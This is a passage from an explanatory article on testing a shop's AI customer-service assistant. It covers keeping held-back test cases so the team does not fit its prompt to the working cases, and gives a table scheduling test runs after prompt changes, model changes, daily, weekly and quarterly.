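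The remedy is to hold back perhaps a quarter of the cases and use them only for release decisions. Near-copies should stay in the same group, since holding back one kettle complaint is pointless if the team tunes its prompt on nine similar ones. If the assistant passes 97 per cent of the working cases but only 90 per cent of comparable held-back ones, the team has probably fitted its prompt to the working cases. Once the team has changed the prompt to fix a held-back failure, the shop should move that case to the working group and replace it. The safest replacements are requests that arrive after the team has finished the candidate, because they can't have influenced it.

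### What to run and when

Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed suite after any change of model, prompt or retrieval method and after major changes to the documents. Small changes count too, since OpenAI had expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. For the shop, a reasonable schedule might be:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every change to the prompt, policy or code | Tests with stored replies; all working cases once on the live model; repeated runs of the must-hold cases and of any case that flips from pass to fail |
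| Every model change | The same on both versions, with all changes combined; results by slice; the held-back cases; 50 pairs of replies for people to read without labels |
| As soon as a supplier announces a retirement | Enough extra runs of the baseline to complete the stored results |
| Every day | Short fixed prompts to detect unannounced changes; a check for new retirement dates, which OpenAI includes in its list of models |
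| Every week | A few dozen recorded requests through the shop's full software |
| Every three months | New recordings from recent traffic; removal of stale cases; a check of some baseline answers against the current policy; new measurements of the comparison's false alarms and misses |
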